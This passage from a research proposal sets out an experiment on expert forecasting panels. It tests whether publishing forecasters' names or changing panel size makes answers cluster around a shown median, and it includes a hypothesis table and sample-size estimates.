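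The organisers would tell each member that they belong to a panel of five or a panel of 500, and would publish that panel's mean. Every member would see the median of a group of 20 people. If that group were larger for the larger panel, a sensible person would learn more from it, and the difference would look like an effect of panel size.

For half of the members, the organisers would publish each person's name and forecast beside the panel's mean. The other members would stay anonymous. The table lists the results expected under each hypothesis.

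| Hypothesis | Seeing an earlier median | Panel of 500 instead of five | Named instead of anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only share evidence they already had | No change | No change | No change |
| Experts defer to others' judgement | Answers move toward the median and ranges narrow, named or not | No change | No change |
| Experts gain by agreeing in public | Answers move toward the median, and move further if named | Dispersion falls among named members | Dispersion falls and ranges widen |
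| Experts gain by standing apart in public | Named members move toward the median less, or move away from it | Dispersion rises among named members | Dispersion rises |

More than one of these hypotheses could be true. The most useful test is whether named members react more strongly than anonymous members to the median they saw. Someone who uses the median only as information should react the same way whether or not anyone will see her name.

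Some people may dislike disagreeing with others, even in private. In this design they would look like people who defer, except that people who defer should also become more certain. To check for hidden beliefs, the organisers could ask named members for a second, confidential forecast and, on the short-term questions, pay for its accuracy. The two forecasts would differ if a member had shaded her public answer, but not if she had deferred. Half the members should give the confidential forecast first, because people like to be consistent and may repeat their first answer.

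Publishing names could affect dispersion much more than panel size does. If names raised r from 0 to 0.5 in the standard example, dispersion in a large panel would fall by a third, from 5 years to 3.3, and about 50 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference on a single question. LEAP, with 339 experts, is large enough for that. Increasing the panel from five to 500 would reduce dispersion among named members by only 12%, and detecting that would take about 500 named members for each panel size. If names raised r only to 0.2, detecting even the effect of names would take about 570 people in each group.

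Every member would have to agree that their name might be published before the organisers assigned them to a group. Otherwise, experts who worry about their reputation could refuse to take part once they learned that their answers would be public, and the named group would be left with people who don't mind disagreeing with their peers.
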